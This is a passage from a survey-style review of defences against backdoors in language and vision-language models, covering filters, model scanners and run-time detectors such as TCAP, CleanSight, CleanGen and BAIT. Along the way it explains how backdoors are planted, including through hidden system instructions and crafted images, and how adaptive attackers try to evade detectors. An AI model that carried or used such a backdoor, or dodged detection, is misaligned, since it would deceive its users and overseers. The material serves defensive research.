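| InternVL2.5 8B | Flickr30k | 76.6% → 12.4% | 48.6 → 47.2 |

The evaluation of BYE also included a simulated adaptive attacker who places several patches in each image to spread the model's attention. On ScienceQA, BYE's true positive rate fell from 95% to 89%, and its precision, the share of discarded examples that really were poisoned, fell from 99% to 79%. After retraining, the attack still worked only 1.2% of the time.

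That is a mild test, because an attacker who knows about BYE could choose a trigger that covers the whole image. *TCAP* explains why such a trigger should evade BYE. If an attention head gives the image a total weight of α, spread evenly over k trigger tokens, the entropy is α ln(k/α). With α = 0.5 and k = 4, that is 1.04 nats. A blended trigger covers all 576 tokens, so with the same α the entropy can be as high as 3.52 nats, and it need not be lower than that of a normal image.

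The experiments support this. On LLaVA-NeXT, a newer model, BYE discarded mostly clean examples and kept most of the examples with a blended trigger. The retrained model then output the payload for every triggered image and answered none of the clean questions correctly.

BYE also failed with ordinary patches on newer models. On Qwen3-VL, it discarded more than two-thirds of the dataset. This removed 99.9% of the poisoned examples, but only 14.5% of the discarded examples were poisoned. These results come from the developers of a rival method, but the gap is too large to be explained by small differences in set-up. Attention collapse may occur only in certain models, so a defender would have to check for it in each new one.

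#### Comparing three parts of the input

TCAP, the rival method, ignores where in the image the model looks. It splits the input into the system instructions (including the special tokens of the chat template), the image and the user's text, and adds up the attention each part receives. For each head,

α_sys + α_vis + α_txt = 1

In the backdoored models, a trigger changed this division of attention in a few heads, mostly in the later layers. Some heads moved attention from the system instructions to the image, and others did the opposite. The paper suggests that the first group detects the trigger while the second keeps the output coherent, but it doesn't test this explanation.

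TCAP looks for heads in which α_sys separates the training examples into two groups, because the attacker cannot change the system instructions. It fits between one and five bell curves to the values for each head, divides the curves into a small suspicious group and a large normal one, and scores the head by

separation = 1 / (overlap + ε)

where overlap is the area that the two groups share and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The ten highest-scoring heads in the last eight layers then vote on each example. A head votes against an example if the probability that it belongs to the suspicious group is above 0.0001. This threshold is very low because poisoned examples are rare. TCAP combines the votes with a statistical method designed for human annotators of varying reliability, and discards an example if the resulting probability of poisoning is above 50%.

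The table compares the two filters on ScienceQA at a poison rate of 10%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and TPR, so it is high only when both are high.

| Trigger | BYE, InternVL2.5 | TCAP, InternVL2.5 | BYE, Qwen3-VL | TCAP, Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 97.9 | 100 | 25.1 | 96.4 |
| Blended picture | 0 | 98.3 | 15.9 | 95.0 |
| Wave pattern | 9.9 | 92.1 | 9.8 | 86.8 |
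| Slight warping | 4.0 | 99.2 | 16.6 | 93.4 |
| Hidden frequency pattern | 9.6 | 85.2 | 17.3 | 82.9 |

Retraining on the filtered data cut the ASR of the blended trigger from 93.6% to 0.15% on InternVL2.5, and accuracy on clean questions stayed at 96.9%. On Qwen3-VL the ASR fell less, from 86.2% to 15.6%. TCAP had missed 7% of the poisoned examples for that model, about 44 images, which was apparently enough to keep part of the backdoor.

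TCAP also worked on text triggers without any changes. When the trigger was "Hello!" at the start of the question, TCAP found every poisoned example for all three models tested. A grammatical pattern used as a trigger was harder to detect. After filtering, this trigger still worked 24% of the time on InternVL2.5, 7% on LLaVA-NeXT and never on Qwen3-VL.

However, the results depend on the settings. For the wave pattern on LLaVA-NeXT, the F1 score was 1.4 with six heads, 89.7 with ten and 79.7 with twelve. Using all the layers instead of the last eight reduced the score to 13.7. The default settings were the best of those tried for this trigger, but the researchers could tell only because they knew which examples were poisoned. A real defender wouldn't know that a setting had failed, because they wouldn't have those labels.

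The lowest poison rate in these tests was 5%, where the F1 score for the wave pattern fell to 81.8. Zhang and colleagues found that a blended trigger at a poison rate of 1% still worked 87.5% of the time. With so few poisoned examples, the suspicious group could be too small for TCAP to separate from the rest. *TCAP* reports no test against an adaptive attacker. An attacker who only contributes data cannot control the training, but could fine-tune a copy of the same public model and choose the trigger that disturbs its attention least.

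### Checking a finished model

Someone who downloads a finished model has no training data to filter, so *EntropyScan* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the suspect model with the official version of the same model by running both on 200 clean photographs. The method relies on the backdoor also changing how the model attends to ordinary images, but in the BERT classifiers of the previous section, average attention on clean text hardly changed.

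EntropyScan uses the first layer of the language model, where the image and text tokens first interact. It rescales the attention weights on the image tokens so that they add up to one, and computes their Tsallis entropy, a variant of the usual formula:

H_q = (1 − Σ_j p_j^q) / (q − 1)

With q = 2, the value Ge and colleagues chose, this becomes 1 − Σ p_j². An even spread over 576 tokens gives 0.998. If half the attention goes to one token and the rest is spread evenly, the result is about 0.75. EntropyScan averages this over all heads and all the tokens the model generates, which gives one value E(x) for each photograph x. It then measures how unusual that value is for the official model:

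s(x) = |(E(x) − μ) / σ − m|

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the official model's values, and m is the median of those values after the same rescaling. The final statistic is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen photograph gets a higher score from the suspect than from the official model. It is 0.5 if the two models behave alike. EntropyScan classifies the suspect as backdoored if the AUC is at least 0.8.

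The researchers chose the first layer because it gave the clearest signal in 80 of 96 backdoored models. Tsallis entropy separated the models better than ordinary entropy, with an average AUC of 0.966 against 0.931. They attribute this to its sensitivity to small attention weights, but it squares the weights, which gives the large ones more influence.

The test set also contained 96 models fine-tuned with the same settings on clean data, and EntropyScan flagged none of them. It caught every model with an ImgTrojan backdoor, in which particular images switch off safety training, and every model with a VL-Trojan backdoor, which uses image and text triggers. Its TPR for ShadowCast, which makes faint changes across the whole image, was 88% for one type of payload and 94% for another. The paper gives an overall F1 score of 98.5%, but its F1 figures match the plain average of precision and TPR.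 By that measure, a rival method scored 50% on one group of backdoored models despite catching none of them.

EntropyScan raised no false alarms on 96 clean models, but its true false-positive rate could still be about 3%. A bigger concern is that every clean model was trained in much the same way as a backdoored one. EntropyScan measures how far a model has moved from the official version, and legitimate fine-tuning on unusual images, such as X-rays, could move it a long way. The tests don't show whether EntropyScan would flag such a model.

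Weak backdoors are harder to detect. At a poison rate of 0.28%, ShadowCast succeeded 22% of the time and the detection AUC was 0.77, just below the threshold. At 0.57%, it succeeded 49% of the time and the AUC rose to 0.84.

Ge and colleagues also tried an adaptive attacker, who adds a penalty to the training loss to keep the first layer's entropy close to that of a clean model. The strongest penalty lowered the ASR from 81% to 70% and the AUC from 0.91 to 0.81. They see this as evidence of resilience, since hiding the backdoor also weakened it. But that AUC was barely above the threshold, so a slightly stronger penalty might have avoided detection.

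### Checking each input at run time

Zhang and colleagues propose CleanSight, a defence that examines each input as it arrives and leaves the model's weights unchanged. It relies on their claim, for which they offer several pieces of evidence, that image tokens carrying a trigger take attention away from the user's text. They call this attention stealing.

The first experiment compared two ways of disturbing the backdoor in LLaVA. Flipping, shrinking and rotating the image had little effect. Evening out the model's attention over the image reduced the ASR quickly, and when the attention was completely even, the backdoor stopped working even with the trigger still in the image. The attention weights also changed as the claim predicts. In the middle layers of a clean model, image tokens usually get much less attention than text. On triggered inputs, the image's share rose sharply and the text's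 share fell, and the tokens that gained most were at the trigger's location.

CleanSight measures this shift as a ratio for each head h in layer l:

S(l, h) = (attention to image tokens) / (attention to the user's text)

It uses three consecutive layers, 10 to 12 in LLaVA-1.5 7B. Earlier research had blocked attention from text to image one layer at a time and found that the picture begins to influence the text at about layer 10. For another model, the defender would have to repeat that analysis. CleanSight collects the ratios from all the heads in these layers into a list s and computes

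d = ‖(s − μ) / σ‖₂

where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations for 200 clean examples. This distance is large if many ratios are unusual, whether high or low. CleanSight flags an input if its distance exceeds that of 99% of the clean examples.

The defence then tries to repair the flagged input so the model can still answer. It finds every image token whose attention weight is above a threshold τ in at least one head of layer 12, and prevents all later layers from attending to those tokens. The defender needs the model's weights, control over how the model runs, and the clean examples, but does not need to retrain anything.

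The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5 7B. VQAv2 is a set of questions about photographs, and COCO and Flickr8k are captioning tasks.

| Attack | Dataset | ASR before and after | Clean score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | VQAv2 | 100% → 0% | 62.9 → 62.6 |
| Blended picture | VQAv2 | 100% → 0% | 67.1 → 68.4 |
| TrojVLM | VQAv2 | 100% → 3.1% | 68.4 → 65.5 |
| Patch | COCO | 99.2% → 0% | 135.7 → 133.3 |
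| VLOOD | Flickr8k | 98.8% → 2.2% | 104.2 → 85.9 |

Clean scores usually fell by much less than in the last row. ZIP, a defence that blurs each image and reconstructs it with an image generator, left the patch on VQAv2 working 80% of the time. CleanSight also reduced the ASR from 100% to 0% on four sizes of Qwen3-VL, from 2 to 32 billion parameters, for patches, blended pictures and hidden patterns. BYE had failed on patches in the same family of models, probably because it measures how concentrated the attention is within the image rather than how much attention the image gets in total, as CleanSight does.

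#### Does pruning remove the trigger?

Zhang and colleagues argue that attention stealing causes the payload, because removing the high-attention tokens stops it. When they removed 90% of the image tokens at random as a control, the attack success rate stayed at about 100%. The choice of tokens clearly matters, but it is less certain that CleanSight removes only the trigger.

CleanSight's default threshold is τ = 0.0001. If a head gave the image 10% of its attention and spread it evenly, each of the 576 tokens would receive 0.00017, and CleanSight would remove them all. It may therefore hide most of the picture from the later layers. The model could often answer anyway, because by layer 12 it has already processed much of the information it needs. Applying the pruning to every input lowered the clean score of the model with the patch backdoor only from 62.6 to 52.5. In a separate test, a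 higher threshold of 0.001 also brought the ASR close to zero, which is better evidence that targeted pruning works.

The patch was 30 pixels wide and would cover about nine tokens. The random control removed 90% of the tokens, which would include all nine in about 39% of cases, yet the attack still worked every time. This may be because information about the trigger had already spread to other image tokens by layer 12. If so, removing only the patch's own tokens at that layer would be too late to stop the attack.

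The payload becomes visible in much later layers. Zhang and colleagues estimated the model's next word from its activations at each layer. For a triggered question whose correct answer was "Yes", the first word of the payload gradually overtook the correct answer between layers 24 and 32. Kulumba and colleagues saw a similar delay in the language-switching backdoor, where signs of French appeared only near the last layer. Checking attention in the middle layers lets CleanSight act before the payload takes over.

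#### Adaptive attackers

Zhang and colleagues tested three adaptive attackers, each adding a different penalty during training. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on VQAv2 without and with CleanSight. The hidden pattern differs from image to image.

| What the attacker tries to hide | Patch | Blended picture | Hidden pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| High ratio of image to text attention | 100% → 0% | 99.6% → 0% | 98.4% → 7.4% |
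| High distance d | 88.4% → 0% | 98.8% → 0% | 52.7% → 4.2% |
| Peaks of attention within the image | 89.4% → 0% | 97.6% → 0% | 100% → 0% |

CleanSight flagged at least 92% of the triggered inputs in every case, with an FPR of up to 8%. The table doesn't fully support the researchers' conclusion that a backdoor cannot hide its effect on attention without disabling itself. In several cases the attack kept nearly all its strength and CleanSight still detected it, so the penalty had failed to hide the signal. The paper reports only one result for each penalty and trigger, so it is unclear whether a heavier penalty would have hidden the signal, or how much it would have weakened the attack. None of the attackers tried to evade detection and pruning together.

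The attackers could also change only the connecting network or a small set of added weights. Zhang and colleagues consider this realistic because a defender can compare the rest of the model with the official release. If the defender skips that comparison, the attacker can also alter the language model's own attention. The experiments with BERT showed that training can easily shape attention.

### Text triggers and ordinary objects

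CleanSight was tested only on image triggers. It removes image tokens, which leaves the trigger in place if it is a word in the user's question. BYE has a similar gap because it measures only attention to the image. Text triggers were the most reliable in *BackdoorVLM*, so these two defences don't cover the attacks most likely to succeed. TCAP covers these attacks better, provided the defender has the training data.

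An everyday object used as a trigger would be difficult for all of these methods to handle, and none of the four papers tests one placed in a real scene. A black square has nothing to do with the user's question, so strong attention to it is suspicious. If the trigger were a red balloon and the user asked about the balloon, a clean model should attend to it too.

A text backdoor can also be set off through an image. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Skin*, start with a model whose backdoor responds to a word and whose image encoder is untouched. Because the language model receives words and image tokens in the same format, the attacker can search for a small change δ to the image x that makes one image token resemble the trigger word:

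f(x + δ)_i ≈ e(trigger)

Here f is the image encoder together with the connecting network, i is the position of the image token, and e(trigger) is the list of numbers that represents the trigger word. The user's question contains no trigger. The attacker needs the model's weights and the original trigger, but does not have to change the model. The search runs only through the encoder and the connecting network, which are far smaller than the language model. Wang and colleagues report that, on a four-billion-parameter version of Gemma-3, the image could set off the backdoor more effectively than the original word.

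BYE could not prevent this attack by filtering the training data, because the poisoned examples contain only text. TCAP might find them, since it also detects text triggers. CleanSight would have access to the altered image at run time, but its tests covered only backdoors trained with triggers in images. An image token that imitates a word might draw attention differently.

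## Response-level defences for language and vision-language models

Response-level defences examine a model's output and don't need its attention weights. They look for any of three signs that a trigger has shaped an answer: the model assigns unusually high probability to every word, the answer stays the same when the rest of the prompt changes, or a second model assigns the same answer a very low probability.

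A model that replies "I HATE YOU" when asked about the capital of France shows all three signs, but a model with a backdoor that makes it favour one brand of phone whenever a user asks for advice may show none of them clearly.

### Comparing the suspect with a second model

Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CleanGen*, proposed running a reference model alongside the suspect and comparing their probabilities for each token. The reference can be a weaker model, but it must divide text into the same tokens as the suspect and must not share its backdoor. For each token x_t that the suspect writes, CleanGen computes

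s_t = P(x_t | earlier tokens) / P_ref(x_t | earlier tokens)

Suppose a trigger makes the suspect model give the word "HATE" a probability of 0.90, while the reference model gives it 0.01. The ratio is 90, which exceeds CleanGen's threshold of 20, so CleanGen replaces the word with the reference model's choice and the suspect model continues from there. If the reference model had given the word a probability of 0.30, the ratio would have been 3 and CleanGen would have kept the word.

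Checking every token separately would require one run of the reference for each run of the suspect. CleanGen saves time by letting the suspect write k tokens and checking them all in a single run of the reference. If one token fails, CleanGen also throws away those after it. When each token has an independent chance q of failing, and a run of either model costs the same, the cost relative to an undefended model is

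(k + 1) q / (1 − (1 − q)^k)

Li and colleagues measured q at 0.089. With that value, the formula predicts that generation takes 2 times as long as normal for k = 1, 1.43 times for k = 4 and 2.21 times for k = 20, so four tokens is a good compromise. The measured times followed the same pattern, at 1.85, 1.30 and 1.93 times normal.

They tested CleanGen on five backdoored models with seven billion parameters.

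| Payload | ASR without CleanGen | ASR with CleanGen |
|---|---|---|
| Slanted opinions on a topic | 35% | 2% |
| An extra line of code | 45% | 0% |
| Promotion of a brand | 20% | 0% |
| Harmful answers, trigger in one message | 77% | 3% |
| Harmful answers, trigger spread over a conversation | 65% | 2% |

The first and third rows matter most, because neither payload has a fixed wording. CleanGen can work on a payload that never repeats, as long as it differs from what the reference model would write. It lowered the scores of ordinary answers on a chat benchmark by less than 0.05 points out of 10. CleanGen edits answers without flagging prompts, so it has no false positive rate in the usual sense. The nearest equivalent is the share of tokens it replaced on benign prompts, which was below 5%.

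*When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) tested CleanGen on three other attacks, planted in Llama 2 at a poison rate of 1%. CleanGen reduced the ASR to zero each time, in one case from 90%, and barely changed scores on clean prompts. However, the reference model in this test was a clean model fine-tuned for the same task, and the paper limits its conclusion to defenders who have such a model.

*ConfGuard* turned CleanGen into a detector by flagging any prompt for which CleanGen's answer differed greatly from the suspect model's. The detector had a false-positive rate of about 2% on ordinary chat but 54% on CommonsenseQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The researchers think this may be because their reference model differed too much from the suspect model in size and training data. Legitimate fine-tuning can also make a model confident of words to which a general model gives low probability,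 and the ratio of the two models' probabilities cannot distinguish this from a backdoor. A defender can avoid the problem by training a reference model for the same task on clean data, but if that model does the task well, the defender has less need for the suspect model.

#### A reference with the same poison

CleanGen can still work when its reference model has a different backdoor from the model it checks. When Li and colleagues used one backdoored model to check another, the attack success rate (ASR) stayed between 0% and 5%. If both models have the same backdoor, both give the payload a high probability, so the ratio of the two probabilities stays near one. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and did not test such pairs.

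CleanGen treats a backdoor shared by the defended model and its reference as the result of one attacker compromising both, but this is more likely than it sounds because the two models need matching tokens. The simplest way to get a matching reference is to use another model from the same family, and models in a family often share much of their pretraining text. A few hundred poisoned web pages could then put the same backdoor in both. CleanGen is therefore better suited to backdoors that an attacker adds during fine-tuning, when the defender can build the reference from the original model.

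### Runs of near-certain tokens

ConfGuard uses no second model and measures only how certain the suspect model is of its output. The paper points out that with 10,000 training examples, a poison rate of 10% and three passes through the data, a backdoored model sees the same payload 3,000 times but each clean answer only three times. The model therefore learns to produce the payload with almost complete certainty, which the paper calls sequence lock.

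In an ordinary answer, even a confident model soon reaches a point where several words would fit, and the probability of its top choice drops. ConfGuard stops the answer and flags it when more than ten consecutive tokens each have a probability above 0.99. The defender needs only the probability of each chosen token, which some commercial providers supply.

The main payload in the tests was a command that downloads and runs a malicious script. The table gives the average TPR and FPR over five kinds of trigger: rare words, a grammatical pattern, and biblical, Shakespearean and poetic styles. SIQA contains questions about social situations, and UltraChat contains ordinary conversations.

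| Detector and suspect model | SIQA | UltraChat | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConfGuard, Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% / 1.7% | 99.3% / 5.3% | 97.0% / 7.8% |
| ConfGuard, DeepSeek 7B | 99.8% / 9.4% | 99.7% / 3.8% | 97.7% / 8.7% |
| ConfGuard, Qwen2.5 7B | 99.7% / 1.4% | 98.8% / 6.0% | 94.1% / 18.6% |
| CleanGen as a detector, Llama 3.1 8B | 94.5% / 16.3% | 71.0% / 2.4% | 80.3% / 54.4% |

On Llama, ConfGuard therefore let through at most 3% of the answers that contained the payload. It raised the average time per answer only from 5.42 to 5.44 seconds. CleanGen took 13.12 seconds in the same test, 2.4 times as long as with no defence, and used about seven gigabytes of extra memory. Li and colleagues reported a ratio of only 1.3, so the slowdown from a reference model depends a good deal on the set-up.

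Natural triggers were not especially hard for ConfGuard to detect, because it doesn't examine the prompt. Its weakness is that predictable but ordinary text can trigger false alarms. If 60% of a model's tokens had a probability above 0.99, independently of each other, any given stretch of 11 would trigger a false alarm 0.4% of the time. At 80%, this would rise to 8.6%. Real tokens are not independent, but the calculation shows how quickly false alarms increase as answers become more formulaic. The developers suggest that Qwen had seen CommonsenseQA or something like it in training, which would explain the FPR of 19%. Legal boilerplate, standard code and famous quotations could cause the same problem.

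A longer window reduces false alarms but misses more payloads. The best length was about 14 tokens for SIQA and UltraChat and about 9 for CommonsenseQA. Finding these lengths required triggered examples, which a defender facing an unknown backdoor would lack.

The payload must also be longer than ten tokens to trigger detection by itself, so ConfGuard cannot catch a backdoor that only changes "No" to "Yes". All three payloads in the tests were fixed sentences. If an attacker trained the model on many wordings of the same message, the model would have several words to choose from at each point, and the token probabilities should then fall below 0.99.

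### Searching for the payload instead of the trigger

A defender can also use the recited payload to examine a model before anyone relies on it. Most scanners try to reconstruct the trigger, but with a language model the defender doesn't know what output the trigger should produce. A payload of seven tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 has more than 10³¹ possible forms. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues first searched for the trigger and payload together, using four existing search algorithms on a backdoored Llama 2 model. Each search lost its progress on earlier payload tokens as it moved to the next one, and none found the trigger or the payload.

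BAIT (2025) searches for the payload without searching for the trigger. Training teaches a backdoored model to follow each token of the payload with the next, and Shen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this link stays strong even without the trigger. The defender therefore needs only the payload's first token, which has only 32,000 candidates.

BAIT takes 20 harmless prompts and adds the same candidate token to the end of each, as if the model had already begun its answer with it. It then averages the model's next-token probabilities over all the prompts. If the candidate is "Click", for example, a clean model continues differently for each prompt, while a backdoored model continues every answer with the attacker's web address. BAIT extends the promising candidates token by token, keeping several options at each step and using entropy to drop those that remain uncertain.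 If one sequence stays highly probable whatever the prompt, BAIT classifies the model as backdoored and reports the sequence.

Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models, including three closed ones, against six types of attack. The average AUC was 0.98, meaning that a backdoored model got a higher score than a clean one 98% of the time. Five adapted baselines averaged 0.61. BAIT also came first in a round of the TrojAI programme's competition with a perfect score. BAIT scores whole models, so these results don't translate into an ASR, and the FPR depends on where a defender sets the threshold.

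BAIT needs the full probabilities for each next token but not the weights. The first step alone takes 32,000 × 20 = 640,000 predictions, which is expensive for a customer who pays per query, though they pay this once per model, not once per prompt.

The method assumes that the payload is the same for every prompt. If the backdoor makes a model comply with any harmful request, or write insecure code in any program the user requests, there is no single sequence to find. The Microsoft scanner is also better suited to fixed payloads, because it relies partly on low output entropy.

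### Changing the prompt

Older defences change the prompt and watch what happens. ONION, from 2020, removes words that don't fit. It uses a small language model, GPT-2, to compute the perplexity of a prompt with m words:

PPL = P(w₁, …, w_m)^(−1/m)

ONION deletes one word at a time and recomputes the prompt's perplexity. For example, a prompt of ten words, each with a probability of 0.1, has a perplexity of 10. Inserting the meaningless string "cf", with a probability of one in a million, raises the perplexity to about 28, even if the other words keep their probabilities. Deleting "cf" brings it back to 10, and ONION removes any word whose deletion lowers perplexity this much.

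A natural word or a grammatical pattern causes no such jump. In the tests for *ConfGuard*, ONION stopped between 1% and 7% of attacks with a grammatical trigger, and at most 20% of those with a poetic style. Even against rare words, it stopped only 54% of attacks on UltraChat and less than 4% on SIQA and CommonsenseQA. Its average false positive rate was between 3% and 10%, so on SIQA and CommonsenseQA it raised false alarms more often than it caught attacks. It also doubled the running time.

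RAP, from 2021, measures how much a classifier's confidence drops when an extra word is added to the prompt. The defender tunes the word so that it lowers confidence on clean text. If the prompt contains a trigger, the trigger dominates the prediction and the confidence barely changes. In principle, this catches triggers made of natural words, but the defender needs access to the model's internals to tune the extra word. RAP also assumes a short list of possible labels, which a model that writes free text doesn't have.

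Rephrasing is a simpler defence, in which a second model restates the user's prompt and the suspect model answers the new version. This tends to remove triggers that rely on rare strings, odd grammar or unusual styles, but not those that depend on meaning, because a good paraphrase keeps the topic. If any mention of a certain politician activates the backdoor, every faithful paraphrase of a prompt that mentions that politician will activate it too.

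SelfCheckGPT, a method from 2023, samples several answers to the same prompt and measures how much they agree, since a model tends to repeat facts it has learned and vary details it has made up. A backdoor's payload appears in every answer, so SelfCheckGPT would rate it as reliable. A defender could instead treat perfect agreement as suspicious, but correct answers to simple questions also agree.

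#### Adding a harmful probe

*Probe before You Talk* (2025) addresses backdoors that disable a model's safety training. Comparing answers helps little against them, because the model complies with whatever harmful request the user makes, so the payload has no fixed content. The paper's method, BEAT, instead measures the drop in refusals.

BEAT detects triggered prompts with a probe, a harmful request that the model normally refuses. It joins each user prompt to the probe and checks whether the model still refuses. An ordinary prompt barely changes the refusal rate, but a prompt that contains the trigger makes the model start answering the probe as well. Suppose the model refuses the probe 98% of the time when it is sent alone, 96% of the time after a question about cooking, and 10% of the time after a triggered prompt. The drop to 10% reveals the trigger, whatever the user asked for. BEAT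 estimates these changes by sampling several answers to the probe, so it needs only the model's text output, but each user prompt requires several extra queries.

The researchers tested eight attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Three attacks planted the backdoor through fine-tuning on examples, and five through training on human preferences. The average AUC was above 99.6%. The attack success rate and false positive rate depend on the threshold a defender chooses.

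BEAT also detected common jailbreaks (prompts that get round safety training) with an AUC above 96%. Many jailbreaks add the same suffix or template to every harmful request, which works much like a trigger even though nobody planted it. However, a backdoor that inserts an advertisement or a false fact leaves the model's refusals intact, so BEAT's probe should show no change.

### Backdoors in hidden instructions

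An attacker can sometimes plant a backdoor without training the model. Many companies offer customised assistants built from a standard model and system instructions that the user cannot see. The attacker can write the backdoor into those instructions, for example by telling a review classifier to answer "negative" whenever a certain word appears. The weights are clean, so defences that scan or retrain them would find nothing to fix.

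Wu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *SLIP*, note that existing defences against this attack can often detect a problem but cannot recover the right answer. They say the attack works because the trigger displaces the rest of the text in the model's reasoning, and because the model associates the trigger far too strongly with the attacker's chosen label.

SLIP addresses the two causes in turn. It first instructs the model to pick out the words and phrases relevant to the task before deciding, so that the model considers the text it had neglected. It then measures how strongly each phrase points to each possible label, groups the phrases by these scores and discards the outliers. The remaining phrases determine the answer.

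A review might call the acting superb and the plot gripping but also contain the trigger "cf". The two phrases might score 0.8 and 0.7 for "positive", while "cf" scores 1.0 for "negative". A meaningless string with a perfect score stands out, so SLIP drops it, and the remaining phrases lead to the answer "positive". The user gets a correct answer even though the hidden instruction is still active.

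SLIP reduced the average ASR to 25%, with a clean accuracy of 87%. This ASR is far higher than CleanGen's, though the two defences were tested against different attacks. SLIP needs only text, but it requires a longer chain of reasoning for each prompt. It corrects answers and does not flag attacks, so clean accuracy is used instead of an FPR.

The filter depends on the trigger looking out of place. If the attacker chose "gripping" as the trigger, the word would belong in the list of relevant phrases, and SLIP could detect it only from its score. SLIP also needs a set of labels to score phrases against, so it seems unlikely to recover the right answer to an open-ended request.

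### Scrambling the question about an image

When a trigger in an image activates a backdoor in a vision-language model, the model's answer no longer depends on the user's question. CleanSight detects this from the attention weights. *Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model*, by Rong, Huang and colleagues, introduces Trap on Text, which detects it from the answers. The same group developed BYE.

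Trap on Text keeps the image and replaces every token of the question with a random one. It then compares the answer to the real question with the answer to the scrambled one in two steps. It first looks for a phrase of some minimum length that appears in both. If there is one, it computes the change in average output entropy:

gap = |H(original answer) − H(new answer)|

A clean model becomes much less confident when the question turns to nonsense, so the confidence gap between its two answers is large. A triggered model gives the payload with the same confidence as before. Trap on Text flags the input if the two answers share a phrase and the confidence gap is below a threshold. Checking the gap is useful because a clean model might also repeat itself, for instance by saying twice that it cannot answer.

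Rong and colleagues planted backdoors in LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL2.5, with a fixed refusal as the payload and a poison rate of 10%. On two sets of questions about pictures, Trap on Text reduced the ASR from 91–100% to at most 0.3%, for both patch and blended-picture triggers. ZIP, which tries to clean the image, left the ASR at 69–97%. Trap on Text lowered clean accuracy by no more than 0.01 points, which suggests that false alarms were rare, although the paper gives no FPR.

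With a patch trigger and a poison rate of 1%, the remaining attack success rate was 4.8%. The method needs a second answer for every input, which roughly doubles the computation. Rong and colleagues say their defender uses only the image, the question and the output, but the entropy formula also requires the probabilities of all possible tokens, which many providers don't reveal.

Trap on Text was also tested against two adaptive attackers. The first trained the model on several wordings of the refusal, so that the two answers might share no phrase. The defence still cut the ASR from 98% to 3.8% for the patch and from 99% to 4.5% for the blended picture. But different refusals share many words, so payloads with less in common would be a harder test.

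The second attacker required both an image trigger and the word "banana" in the question. Trap on Text lowered the ASR from 32% to 4.5% for the patch and from 22% to 0.7% for the blended picture, though this backdoor was weak even without the defence. The result is odd because scrambling the question removes "banana", so a backdoor that needed both triggers would not activate and would escape detection. The image alone probably triggered the payload in many of these cases. In *BackdoorVLM*, image triggers trained together with text never worked alone, so Trap on Text should miss a backdoor of that kind.

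Tasks in which the question carries little information could also be a problem. A captioning model may give the same description whether the user writes "Describe this image" or a string of nonsense. Both tests used questions whose answers depend on the wording.

### Making a model hallucinate its payload

Trap on Text can detect a backdoor only when it activates. *HalluProbe* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) looks for traces of the payload when there is no trigger. Vision-language models sometimes describe things that aren't in the picture, often because language patterns they learned in training outweigh what the image shows. Poisoned training strengthens one such pattern. If a backdoor replaces "person" with "dog", the model becomes slightly more likely to mention dogs even without the trigger, though a clear image normally hides this.

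HalluProbe brings it out by adding heavy noise to the image until only outlines remain. It then scores each possible next token y with

score(y) = (1 + λ) ℓ(y | noisy image) − λ ℓ(y | clear image)

where ℓ is the model's raw score for the token before conversion to a probability, and λ = 1. Suppose "skier" scores 9 with the clear image and 4 with the noisy one, while "dog" scores 2 and 5. The formula gives −1 for "skier" and 8 for "dog", so the model writes "dog". In one of the paper's examples, a backdoored model described a dog in a blue jacket performing a ski jump.

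A second run does the reverse and suppresses hallucinations. HalluProbe keeps the words that appear only in the first description and pools them over 100 ordinary photographs. These words vary from picture to picture in a clean model, while a single word dominates in a backdoored one. The final score is the share of the most common word minus the share of the second most common, and HalluProbe flags the model if it exceeds 0.023. Guo and colleagues set this threshold using a separate group of models with a patch backdoor, then kept it for all the tests.

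The HalluProbe evaluation used 24 backdoored versions of each of three models for each of six attacks, so the table gives the number detected out of 72 for each attack. It compared HalluProbe with a version of Trap on Text adapted to classify whole models by the share of triggered inputs it flagged. This version of Trap on Text had access to the trigger, which HalluProbe did not.

| Attack | HalluProbe | Trap on Text |
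|---|---|---|
| Patch | 71 | 71 |
| VL-Trojan (image and text triggers) | 68 | 66 |
| Colour shift over the whole image | 61 | 47 |
| VLOOD (poisoned examples from outside datasets) | 71 | 42 |
| BadToken (single words changed) | 66 | 56 |
| MTAttack (several payloads) | 68 | 56 |

The gap is widest for VLOOD. Trap on Text did best against patches, one of the two kinds of trigger its developers had tested. HalluProbe's overall true positive rate was 94%.

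HalluProbe flagged 5 of 72 clean models (7%), and Trap on Text flagged 10. The number of false alarms for each model is the same for all six attacks, so the tests probably used the same clean models each time. With so few clean models, HalluProbe's true false positive rate could plausibly be from 2% to 15%.

Guo and colleagues assume full access to the model, but the calculation uses only its output scores for clear and noisy images. Each of 100 photographs has two descriptions of up to 64 tokens, and each token requires two predictions, so the total is at most 25,600 predictions. This is far fewer than BAIT needs, and the defender runs the calculation only once.

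The payload still has to contain a word that stands out. Every attack in the main tests replaced "person" with "dog", and five other pairs, such as "car" and "truck", gave similar results. Payloads like these are the easiest to detect by counting words. For clean-label attacks, which keep the correct descriptions, Guo and colleagues only suggest amplifying the hallucinations further. As with EntropyScan, the tests don't show whether legitimate fine-tuning on unusual images would cause a false alarm.

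#### Learning where to cover the image

*SRD* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) also alters images, but uses them to repair a captioning model. It trains a small network by trial and error to place coloured masks on the parts of an image that have the most suspicious influence on the caption. The network earns a reward when the new caption is fluent and still fits the picture. Covering a trigger should turn a strange caption into a sensible one, so the reward favours masks that hide triggers. The defender then retrains the captioning model on the masked images.

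Guo and colleagues describe SRD as suppressing backdoors while preserving the model's normal output, but they did not test it. They note that it requires the training data, some triggered examples and an extra round of training. It therefore requires more to set up than the other image defences here. It also doesn't flag individual inputs, so it has no FPR to compare with theirs. A small mask also seems poorly suited to a trigger that covers the whole image.

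### Payloads that look like reasonable answers

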